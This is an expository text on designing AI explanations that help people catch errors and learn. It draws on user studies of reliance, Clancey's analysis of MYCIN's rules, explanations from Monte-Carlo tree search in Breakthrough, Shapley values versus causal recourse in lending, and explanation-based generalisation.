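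Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior to the other explanations, which overstates their results, because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. Intervals were significantly better than no explanation and point counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), but that is weak evidence that intervals are better than point counterfactuals. None of the three kinds of explanation made participants significantly better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. Designers could reasonably choose intervals when the user needs to know how much a fact would have to change, but this study doesn't establish that intervals help people catch errors.

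In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis indicated that much of the overall increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

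A fluent writer can make a persuasive case for almost any answer, including a wrong one. The case for a wrong answer will usually contain many true statements, and the user may check those and miss the one false step or the missing fact. Many users don't check at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who first predicted whether a student would drop out and then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the other answer, and 87% of those shown it didn't follow it. The researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well, and the AI agreed with the participants' first choice in that task, which gave them little reason to read on. Participants generally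 spent much longer on suggestions that contradicted their own prediction.

### Helping the user catch errors

Explanations work better when the user can test them against the problem. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer followed it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With a written explanation from the AI, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

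The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel of a pattern. When 27 students saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%) and only their confidence rose. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can easily compare a verbal argument with a verbal problem but struggle to translate it into shapes. They caution that the studies also differed in AI model and explanation quality, so the type of problem may not fully explain the difference. Still, a designer can consider what the user could compare each sentence of a justification with.

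Sources give the user something to compare the answer with when the problem itself doesn't. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), they also found that sources people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. In the justification of route B, the user can verify the city's notice, but couldn't verify a sentence about how carefully the agent had weighed the traffic.

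Stating uncertainty has a more mixed record. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on a model's answer when the model expresses doubt in the first person. This helps only if the doubt appears mainly where the answer is wrong. In the LSAT study, the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw the answer alone. *PaperTrail* describes a study in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance but took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. A designer should therefore check the agent's stated confidence against its past accuracy before showing it, and should say what the uncertainty is about. The driver can learn from "The times can be off by two minutes" that E may be as fast as B, whereas "I may be mistaken" would not help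 her choose a route.

The agent will also be unable to explain some decisions to a particular user in the time available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explaining as a search for a concept that both sides know and that connects to the thing being explained. In the simplest case, the explainer has *R* concepts, *K* of them shared, and tries them one at a time. The expected number of attempts is *R* / (*K* + 1), so with 100 concepts and four in common it takes 20 attempts on average. Each attempt takes time, so it can be rational to give up even though a shared concept exists. People then rely on trust instead. Truong and colleagues warn that trust lets people use a piece of knowledge without being able to adapt it or apply it independently, and that a convincing but spurious explanation may lead them to trust an agent that hasn't earned it.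 When the agent can't explain a decision in the time available, its record on similar decisions is a better justification than a simplified story about this one.

Some measures make the user think before accepting an answer. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them recognise flawed claims. Making one's own choice first was not enough in the hiring experiment, where every participant did so and the displayed reasoning still raised agreement. Users may also dislike being slowed down. *Is That Clear?* notes that measures that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance and still get worse ratings. A team that picks its explanations by user ratings could easily pick the wrong ones. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided argument was rated the most helpful and also led people to accept the most wrong answers.

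## Collecting the material from the agent's own record

A teaching explanation has to name the properties of the situation that determined the decision. The obvious source is the record of the agent's own work, which contains the rules it applied, the moves it tried and the scores it computed. The agent produces this record anyway, and a process explanation is nearly impossible without it, but it may lack most of what a learner needs. The developers of MYCIN discovered this when they tried to teach medical students from its rules.

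### What MYCIN answered when a user typed WHY

MYCIN had about 450 rules by 1979, each linking a set of conditions to a weighted conclusion. The program worked backwards from conclusions to conditions. To find the organism causing an infection, it looked up the rules for identifying organisms and asked the user for the facts their conditions required. A user who wanted to know why the program had asked a question could type WHY.

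Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN asked whether the patient was a *compromised host*, a person with weakened defences against infection. When the user typed WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, because someone who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The user typed WHY again, and MYCIN replied that someone who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third WHY produced rule 543, which had started the chain. Under this rule, in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, steroid treatment is evidence for E. coli (weight 0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

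MYCIN's answers to WHY had high fidelity because it looked up which rule needed the fact and what that rule concluded. But a medical student who types WHY may want to know why steroids should point to E. coli, which MYCIN could not explain.

MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule, 535, came before the steroid rule, 543, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. A student who inferred that doctors should think of alcoholism first would have been wrong to do so. The weights could mislead too, since they combined how likely an organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment.

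GUIDON used the same rules for teaching. In the version that Clancey (1979) describes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, the student plays a consultant. GUIDON introduces a patient, the student asks for facts and proposes organisms, and GUIDON compares these questions and proposals with what MYCIN did on the same case. In a sample session, the student asks how the patient's serious burns matter, and GUIDON answers by restating rule 578, which uses the burns to conclude that Pseudomonas might be present.

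A note attached to rule 578 had better material. Bacteria settle on a severe burn soon after the injury. By the third day, a large class called gram-negative bacteria has taken over, and by the fifth, these bacteria have invaded the tissue well below the surface. A student who reads this can see why the age of the burn might matter, which the rule doesn't mention. But a medical expert had to write the note, and MYCIN didn't use it to make diagnoses.

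Clancey's test for these lessons was whether a student facing new and difficult cases would look for the relevant facts and draw the right conclusions. By 1983 he had found that MYCIN's explanations could do surprisingly little for a student. He based this on a close study of the rules, not a trial with students, but it showed what the explanations lacked.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategy* is the plan that puts questions and hypotheses in order. *Structure* is the set of general categories through which the plan finds the relevant medical facts, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. *Support* is the reason why a rule holds. Applied to the steroids rule, the three kinds look like this:

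| Kind of knowledge | What rule 543 leaves out |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for facts about the patient that widen the list of possible causes |
| Structure | Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that make a patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts may have meningitis from unusual organisms |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

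Another of MYCIN's rules links a low white blood cell count to the same three organisms. In the rule base, these are two separate facts to memorise. A student who has the structure and the support needs only the single idea that a patient with weak defences can fall ill from bacteria already in the body. She can then make a sensible guess about a patient whose defences are weak for some other reason. MYCIN could not have printed this idea because it lacked the concepts, and its rules did not even record that E. coli is a bacterium.

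A rule about treatment shows most clearly why support matters: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule doesn't mention that tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and permanently discolours developing teeth. Clancey recalled in 1993 that he had written an essay about this rule soon after joining the project, because he understood every word but still couldn't see why it was correct.

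A student who knows only the rule will treat the eighth birthday as decisive. If she also knows the reason for it, she can see that the child's stage of growth matters and that the harm to avoid is to the teeth. She can then also tell when to break the rule, because stained teeth are the lesser harm if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline is the drug that would stop it. MYCIN's record of a case in which it withheld the drug would contain the age and the rule number, but nothing that could lead a student to this exception.

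The doctors who supplied the rules were not careless in leaving out the steps between the child's age and the ban on the drug. Those steps are the same for every patient, so a program that only has to choose a drug can skip them. Doctors skip them too, and Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed.

Clancey thought that including the causal steps in the rules, so that one record served both diagnosis and teaching, would often make diagnosis worse. Explaining an infection means describing how the organism entered the body and reached the site, but a doctor usually can't observe that route and infers it after making the diagnosis. A program that had to establish each step first would get stuck on questions that nobody could answer. In his account, experts use the causal story to check a finished diagnosis or to make sense of a strange symptom,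 and otherwise go directly from the evidence to the conclusion. If he is right, even an excellent diagnostic program would leave a poor record for teaching, and the reasons have to be stored alongside the rules.

A stored reason can help a student remember a rule even if the reason is inaccurate. Low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and generations of students remembered this by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have discredited that story, but low glucose is still a sign of the disease. Students can safely use such a story to recall the rule, but not to work out exceptions to it, as they can with the true account of tetracycline.

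### Rebuilding the knowledge

NEOMYCIN was an attempt to supply what MYCIN lacked. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, began by taking MYCIN's rules apart. One of them names the bacterium Diplococcus pneumoniae as a possible cause when five conditions hold. Only the last is the medical point of the rule:

| Condition in MYCIN's rule | What it does there | Where NEOMYCIN puts it |
|---|---|---|
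| The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial | makes the program work from general to specific | a taxonomy of diseases, and a separate strategy for moving through it |
| The evidence is only circumstantial | leaves cases with visible organisms to a twin rule with a lower weight | rules for weighing evidence |
| The patient is at least 17 | stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic | a rule for screening out pointless questions |
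| The patient is an alcoholic | points to the organism | a rule linking the fact to the disease, with its reason |

The reason in the last row is that alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs. MYCIN also applied the principle about circumstantial evidence in 40 pairs of rules but never stated it.

When the strategy is kept separate, the reason for a question can be worth teaching. In a sample case, a four-year-old boy has double vision, a headache and a stiff neck, and NEOMYCIN is considering both chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place, so NEOMYCIN asks whether the boy has symptoms that point to one part of the brain. It is following a strategy rule that says to ask about something that distinguishes two candidate diagnoses when they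 differ in some feature of the disease process. The rule doesn't mention meningitis, so a student could also apply it to a patient with chest pain.

NEOMYCIN also needed knowledge that MYCIN had never contained. Doctors consulted MYCIN after they had suspected meningitis and ordered a culture. The program could interpret the result, but it contained nothing about what should make someone suspect meningitis or what else could cause a headache and a fever. Its users supplied that knowledge, which a student has to learn. Clancey and Letsinger added other, non-infectious causes and a strategy for choosing among them.

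Clancey reports that it took many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what each condition was for. He concluded in 1983 that adding an interactive front end to a good AI program is not enough to make it an adequate teaching system. The 1981 version of NEOMYCIN had only one or two rules for most hypotheses, and the new GUIDON that would use it was still to come. The work is therefore strong evidence of what MYCIN's rules lacked, but it doesn't show how much adding the missing material helped students.

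In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he regretted calling the strategies independent of the domain and preferred "domain-general". He also changed his mind about support. He had treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but now saw it as a *design rationale*, which should explain what was wrong with the earlier version of the model and may need revising as circumstances change. A student should learn who drew up the taxonomy of diseases, where doctors disagree about it, and when it misleads.

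This led him to a different way of teaching with MYCIN. He would have shown students some cases that it handled well, then challenged them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it got wrong and to explain why. The exercise makes an imperfect agent useful, because students have to compare its rules with the disease itself. It requires a teacher or a later test result to establish that MYCIN was wrong.

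### How a search program chooses a move

MYCIN's rules at least contained medical terms. The game-playing agent that Kowalski and colleagues built for Ludii has no such vocabulary. It uses *Monte-Carlo tree search*, which evaluates moves by playing a large number of partly random games from the current position. The program needs to be able to play by the rules, but nobody has to tell it what a good position looks like. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each round of the search into four steps:

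1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows moves through the positions it has stored, preferring moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position with an untried move, it plays that move and stores the new position.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there, with random or nearly random moves, until the game ends.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the statistics of every stored position along the way.

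A common selection rule gives each move the value

average result + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and *C* controls how much it explores. Suppose that *C* is 1, and that the program has tried move A 60 times with an average of 0.6 and move B 10 times with an average of 0.5. A gets 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B gets 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15, so the program tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B keeps losing, its average drops, its bonus shrinks, and the program returns to A.

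When time runs out, the program can play the move with the best average or the one with the most visits. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) lists the second option among several. Either way, the record consists of positions, each with a visit count and an average. It may contain the right answers to thousands of small questions about the game, but it has no entry for a threat, a block or a race.

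Kowalski and colleagues propose to get more out of the search by using statistics that programmers already add to make it stronger. Three of them matter here:

- The average result of a move in all simulated games, whatever the position. It indicates whether the move tends to be good.
- The average result of a pair of moves in sequence. It indicates whether a move tends to be good as a reply to the one before it.
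- The worst and best results still possible from a position. When the two coincide, the program has proved the result and no longer needs to estimate it.

A move's average score can be well below that of a certain win even when the search has proved that the move wins. In the Breakthrough position where the agent played H6-H7, the search had proved that the move wins, but its average score was only 0.4608 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts that score to an estimated 73% chance of winning. The average was lower because some simulated games contained mistakes that turned the win into a loss.

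### One move in Breakthrough

In Breakthrough, each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. Pieces step forward one square, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. In another position White had 25 moves, and after 7,351 rounds of search the agent chose E4-D5. The record allows a comparison with C6-B7, the second-best move:

| Statistic | E4-D5: score | E4-D5: win estimate | C6-B7: score | C6-B7: win estimate |
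|---|---|---|---|---|
| In this position | 0.7482 | 87.41% | 0.4822 | 74.11% |
| Average in any position | 0.2753 | 63.76% | 0.4994 | 74.97% |
| Average as a reply to the previous move | 0.7198 | 85.99% | 0.4763 | 73.82% |

C6-B7 does about equally well by every measure, which makes sense because it puts a piece one step from the far side. E4-D5 is unremarkable on average but very strong here, so its value depends on the context.

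The statistic for E4-D5 as a reply to Black's last move may mostly reflect the current position. It rests on 5,411 trials, and the search tried E4-D5 in the current position 5,146 times. If the first count includes the second, as seems likely, only 265 trials come from other positions. The estimated win rate in those trials is about 58%, close to the 59% or so that E4-D5 scores in other positions generally. If so, E4-D5 is strong because of something in this particular position, and there is little sign that it is a good reply to Black's move in others.

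The agent turned these numbers into a short text that wrongly puts the reply E4-D5 "at least 85.99%" ahead of the other moves. That figure is the move's own win estimate, and its lead over C6-B7 is about 12 points. The error comes from the template that words the text, so it would mislead a reader who trusts the text because it comes straight from the search.

A learner of Breakthrough can see from the count of 25 moves and the lead of 13.30 points that there is one move to find here and how many points are lost by missing it, which helps in choosing positions to study. The sentence about averages shows that at least three other moves are better in general, so the learner has reason not to make a habit of E4-D5 and to look for something special in this position. The text doesn't identify what that is, so the learner has to work out from the board whether E4-D5 captures a piece, stops one,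 or clears a path.

Some sentences in the agent's texts are only about the search. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent explained that it had rejected a move with a win estimate 0.02 points higher because that move had a lower visit count. An engineer might want to know that, but it doesn't teach a player anything about the game.

The text for H6-H7 comes closer to a lesson, because it includes the likely continuation: Black moves from E3 to E2, and White moves from H7 to G8 and wins. With the rules of the game, a reader can reconstruct the reason. Before H6-H7, White's piece and Black's are both two steps from the far side, and it is White's turn. Black could capture on H7 only from G8, and because the win is certain, Black can't have a piece there. A teaching explanation could therefore be:

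> Both sides are two steps from winning and White moves first. Black has no piece on G8, so it cannot stop White's piece on H7.

This explanation gives two decisive properties, and a learner can check both by changing the position. If Black's piece were already on E2, H6-H7 would lose, because Black would reach the far side first. If Black had a piece on G8, it would capture White's piece. The agent's record contained the line of play and the proof, but a person had to supply the idea of a race and notice that G8 mattered.

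One could collect the missing material for E4-D5 in a similar way, by moving or removing one black piece at a time and running the search again. If E4-D5 stops being best when a certain piece disappears, that piece was part of the reason. Each change costs another search, and someone still has to say what the decisive pieces have in common. (Deriving a general condition from one case is a separate task, as is finding concepts inside a neural network such as the chess program AlphaZero.)

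Kowalski and colleagues offer their texts as a proof of concept, report no test with players, and plan to use language models to improve the wording. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, already go further by using a language model to answer questions about a decision from the recorded search. Their system extends the search when the record has too little evidence for an answer. This is a sensible way to collect more material. But if the evidence consists of visit counts, values and risks, a sentence about a race or a threat must come from the language model's own knowledge, and the designer should check it on the board like any other claim about the game.

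### What decides the output and what decides the outcome

Changing a position and searching again works well in games because the search uses the game's actual rules, so the result is true of the game, apart from search errors. Most agents instead have to rely on a world model learned from data. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues distinguish explanations of an agent's decisions, of its algorithm, and of the environment as its world model represents it. They add that the third kind may have to cover discrepancies between the model and reality. When the two differ, a feature can determine the agent's output without affecting what happens in the world.

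Suppose a lender's program scores applicants only by how many credit accounts they have open. In the data, the number of accounts has a correlation of 0.8 with income, which the program doesn't use. Suppose also that only income affects whether people can repay. Both features are on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score equals the value for accounts, so an applicant with 1 on both features scores 1. How much of her score is due to each feature?

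Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers. Both use *Shapley values*, which reveal the features one at a time, note how much each changes the expected score, and average over all the orders in which one could reveal them. The answers differ in what happens when income comes first:

- If learning the income also tells us something about the accounts, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.8, and learning the accounts adds the remaining 0.2. In the other order, accounts add 1 and income adds nothing. On average, accounts get (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 and income gets (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.
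- If we set the income and leave the accounts as they were, the expected score stays at 0, because the program doesn't use income. Accounts get 1 and income gets 0 in either order.

The method that sets features independently is *true to the model*, and the one that respects the correlation is *true to the data*. Neither gives the answer that a learner needs:

| Question | Accounts | Income |
|---|---|---|
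| What does the program use? | 1 | 0 |
| What do the data associate with the score? | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| What would change the ability to repay? | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the example's assumptions about the world. It cannot be derived from the program or from the correlation alone, which would be 0.8 whether income led people to open accounts or the other way round.

An explanation that is true to the data can still bring the reader closer to how the world works. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. Ranking the genes by the method that respects correlations recovered more of the 40. The model tended to use one gene from each correlated group, so spreading the credit across the group included real causes that the model had left out. In the lending example, spreading the credit gives some to income,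 but also to anything else that correlates with accounts, including features that have no effect on repayment.

For loans, the same researchers recommend being true to the model. They trained a model on data from a lending website, ranked the features for each applicant by both methods, and changed the features to average values one at a time in ranked order. Following the ranking that was true to the model reduced the predicted risk of default far more. But they measured predicted risk, not whether anyone became more likely to repay. By that measure, opening some accounts would count as a large improvement for an applicant in the example above, even if it didn't make them more likely to repay.

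*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this case. Someone can raise her credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts without becoming better able to repay a loan. In the notation from the first section, she changes *g*, the model's answer, but not *f*, the correct answer. If a lesson on who is a good borrower included "open more accounts", it would be wrong even though it described the program accurately.

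König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the program's decision *acceptance* and a change in the underlying fact *improvement*. *Recourse* is advice to a rejected person on how to get a different decision. The usual methods look for the cheapest action that leads to acceptance. Theirs looks for the cheapest action *a* that makes improvement likely enough:

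P(*Y* = 1 | do(*a*), *x*) ≥ γ

Here *x* describes the person now, *Y* = 1 means that she really is qualified, and γ is her requested probability. The expression do(*a*) means that she carries out the action *a*, which is different from merely observing that people with many accounts tend to repay.

They tested this on simulated people, so they knew the true effects of each action. In one test, a program predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The advice from the two usual methods was only to polish their GitHub profiles, which made almost nobody more skilled. The new method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort but did raise skill. Advice aimed only at getting accepted also tended to fail when the researchers replaced the program with an equally accurate one trained on the same data.

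Such advice can even stop working because people follow it. As König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, applicants can use tools that post to GitHub automatically every day. If many do, the activity stops indicating skill, and the next version of the program may ignore it. A master's degree should keep its value, because studying for it teaches people something about software.

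An applicant may nonetheless have good reason to ask what the program uses. According to the 2022 paper, if she wants to contest a rejection, the explanation must be true to the model. In one of its examples, a program refuses a person entry to an event because it associates her country of origin with a high risk of Covid. She needs to be told that her origin decided the output even though it has no effect on her risk. Giving her sound advice about vaccination instead would hide the fault. The program's use of her origin is therefore grounds for contesting the decision, but a lesson on avoiding infection should include it only as an example of an error.

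Finding out which features matter in the world is difficult. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup assumed correct causal knowledge in their tests, which they acknowledge is rarely available in practice. A designer who has only the lender's program can learn that accounts count for 1 and income for 0. To teach someone what makes a good borrower, she needs evidence from elsewhere, such as what happened to repayments when people's incomes rose or fell for reasons unrelated to their borrowing.

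## Stating how far a property generalises

A justification only has to cover the case being decided, but a learner will probably never meet that exact case again. A teaching explanation also has to cover which other cases the decisive property determines, which it doesn't, and what to do in each kind.

If the explanation doesn't state how far a property generalises, the learner will generalise anyway. After seeing 7 win at noughts and crosses by making two lines that each need one more mark, she may decide to make two such lines whenever she can, and she will lose some games.

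### From one example to a rule

In a domain with exact rules, a designer can work out the scope of a property instead of guessing it. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described how a program could do this from a single example. Most learning programs of the time compared many examples and looked for what they had in common, which gives no assurance that a shared feature is more than a coincidence. Explanation-based generalisation starts from a proof that one example succeeds and derives the general rule from that proof. It has four inputs:

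| Input | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|
| Goal concept: what the learner should recognise | a move that forces a win |
| Training example | X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 9, and X takes 7 |
| Domain theory: the rules and facts available for the proof | the eight lines, the order of turns, and the rule that a full line wins |
| Operationality criterion: the terms allowed in the result | things a player can see, such as marks, empty squares and lines |

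The last input is Mitchell and colleagues' requirement that the result be in terms the learner can use. Without it there would be nothing to learn, because "Make a move that forces a win" is already a correct rule, even though a beginner can't apply it.

The first step is to prove from the rules that 7 wins:

1. X has 1 and 7, and 4 is empty, so X could complete a line by taking 4.
2. X has 5 and 7, and 3 is empty, so X could complete a line by taking 3.
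3. O has no line that needs just one more mark, so O can't win on its next turn.
4. O can fill only one square, so 3 or 4 will still be empty.
5. X takes that square and wins.

The second step is to keep only what the proof used. It used X's marks on 1, 5 and 7, the empty squares 3 and 4, and the fact that O had no line to complete. It didn't use the fact that 7 is a corner or that 5 is the centre. It used O's marks on 2 and 9 only in its third line.

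The last step is to replace the particular squares by variables. Let *m* be the square X takes, *a* and *b* two squares X already holds, and *p* and *q* two empty squares:

> If *m*, *a* and *p* form a line, *m*, *b* and *q* form another, and the move leaves O with no line that needs just one more mark, then X wins by taking *m*.

In plain words, the rule is to make two lines that each need one mark, while the opponent has none. It also covers the other winning move, 4, with 7 and 6 as the empty squares. (The two lines cross at *m*, so they can't both need the same square, and the rule doesn't have to exclude that.)

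Replacing every square with a variable would give "X holds two squares, O holds two, and X takes a fifth", which is also true of moves that don't win. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by working backwards through the proof and recording what each step requires. In one of their examples, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. Its training example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on a blue end table. The box weighs 0.1, the program assumes that end tables weigh 5, and a lighter object is safe on a heavier one. The resulting rule is that an object is safe on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The rule omits the colours and replaces the box's measurements with variables, but it keeps the 5 because that number came from the assumption about end tables.

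### Where the rule stops

The second half of the noughts-and-crosses rule is easy to forget, because O had no line to complete in the example. Swapping the marks on 5 and 9 shows why it is there. X now holds 1 and 9, O holds 2 and 5, and it is X's turn:

| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | **O** | **6** |
| **7** | **8** | **X** |

If X takes 7, it again has two lines that each need one more mark, 1-4-7 and 7-8-9. But O then plays 8, completes the column 2-5-8 and wins. X has to take 8 instead, after which every move on both sides is forced and the game ends in a draw.

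Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a program could also generalise from failures, by explaining why a case is not an example of the goal concept. Here, 7 loses because O holds 2 and 5, 8 is empty, and it is O's turn. This proof doesn't use X's lines, so the general rule is that any move that leaves O a line needing one mark loses, however many lines it makes for X, unless it wins immediately. The learner should therefore complete a line if she can, otherwise block O's line if there is one, and only then look for a way to make two lines, though the block may do that too.

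A published rule can have the same gap. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program by Minton that learned a rule from one winning sequence in Gomoku. The rule was to look for three marks in a row with one empty square on one side and two on the other. Adding a fourth mark on the side with two leaves both ends open, and the opponent can block only one. But the rule as they word it has no condition about the opponent, who may already have four in a row with an open end. A player who followed the rule in that position would lose the same way X does by taking 7.

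### What the proof can't supply

The method's conditions are *sufficient* for a win but not *necessary*, so a move that meets them always wins, but other moves can win too. For example, just before the original position, X held only 1, O held 2, and X took 5. That made just one line, 1-5-9, but O had to block it at 9, and X could then win with 4 or 7. A learner who treats the rule as a full account of winning moves would reject 5. A teaching explanation should therefore say "this is one way to win", unless the designer has established that there are no others.

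More examples can widen a rule, but the wider rule may be harder to apply. In another case that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, a program explains that a ceramic mug is a cup partly because one can grasp it by its handle. A conical styrofoam cup has no handle, but one can grasp it because of its shape. The combined rule could require "a handle or a conical shape", which is easy to check but still misses other cups. Or it could require that the object be graspable, which covers more cups, but the learner must then work out what makes something graspable. A designer faces the same choice in noughts and crosses. "Make more threats than your opponent can answer" also applies to Gomoku and chess, but a beginner may not know what counts as a threat. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney replied to the 1986 article with six objections, and one of the main ones concerned its treatment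 of usable terms.

The method also needs a correct theory of the domain, which Mitchell and colleagues consider unrealistic for most real-world learning. An incomplete theory isn't enough for the proof. For example, economic theory suggests that a company's cash reserves might help explain why its share price doubled, and that its president's middle initial doesn't, but it can't be used to prove that the price had to double. MYCIN's rules were similarly incomplete, because they lacked the reasons that Clancey called support.

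A theory can also be complete but too hard to use. The rules of chess determine whether any given opening move leads to at least a draw, but working through the proof is infeasible. Players instead use approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe, and these have exceptions that the rules don't state. Finally, a theory can contradict itself. The program that assumes end tables weigh 5 may calculate a different weight for a particular table from its volume and density, and could then explain the same example in two incompatible ways.

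A designer who has no proof can compare many cases, find a pattern, and then look for a reason behind it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program by Lebowitz that searched voting records in this way. It might find that members of Congress from the Midwest vote for farm subsidies, and then try to explain why. A pattern with a reason deserves more trust than one without, but if the theory is weak, someone can find a plausible reason for a false pattern too.

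### How explaining affects what people learn

People also look for patterns when they explain things, and psychologists have measured when this helps. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, started from the philosophical view that explaining something means showing that it fits a general pattern. If that is right, asking people to explain should make them look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible.

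Participants saw eight drawings of robots, four labelled "glorps" and four labelled "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a rule about bodies was right for 75% of the robots. A rule about feet was right for all of them, since every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat ones, but it was harder to notice because each robot's feet had a different shape. Some participants explained why the robots belonged to their categories, while others spent the same length of time doing something else. All of them then classified new robots and said what they thought the difference between glorps and drents was.

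| Experiment and task | Participants | Used the foot rule | Used the body rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: explain each robot | 75 | 26 | 14 |
| 1: describe each robot | 75 | 6 | 40 |
| 2: explain two robots that fit the body rule | 60 | 22 | 19 |
| 2: explain the two exceptions to it | 60 | 26 | 10 |
| 2: think aloud about two robots that fit | 60 | 8 | 17 |
| 2: think aloud about the two exceptions | 60 | 8 | 22 |
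| 3: explain all the robots | 60 | 17 | 9 |
| 3: study freely | 60 | 8 | 19 |

Explaining helped in all three experiments, but not because it made people pay closer attention to the feet. In the first experiment, people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, and remembered most of the individual robots better, but they named particular shapes ("triangle") instead of what the shapes had in common ("pointy"). Seeing exceptions wasn't enough either, since in the second experiment people who thought aloud about the two exceptions found the foot rule no more often than people who thought aloud about ordinary cases. Those who explained the exceptions were the least likely to settle for the body rule, but they found the foot rule only slightly more often than those who explained ordinary cases.

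These participants produced their own explanations, so the results don't show that reading an explanation has the same effect. Most of those who explained failed to find the foot rule, so a designer who already knows the better rule should not count on learners to discover it.

One rule could sort all the robots correctly, but *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested what happens when the most attractive pattern has exceptions. In its first experiment, 240 participants learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, one feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation, and three irrelevant features. For half the participants, the climate feature always predicted the category. For the other half, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles in each round, and the two could change between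 rounds. Colour always predicted the category, but participants had to memorise the category for each colour. They repeated the set until they classified all ten vehicles correctly or had completed 15 rounds. After each answer, they learned the right category, and then either explained it or said whatever they were thinking.

When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers were slightly faster, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In both cases, the explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse than those who thought aloud.

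The second experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with two exceptions each, and the individuals' names and photographs always identified them. Half of the participants explained each person's behaviour while learning, and the others expected to explain it later. Explaining made no difference to errors when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more errors. They did significantly worse on the exceptions from the second round through the fifth and final round, even though they saw the correct answer every time.

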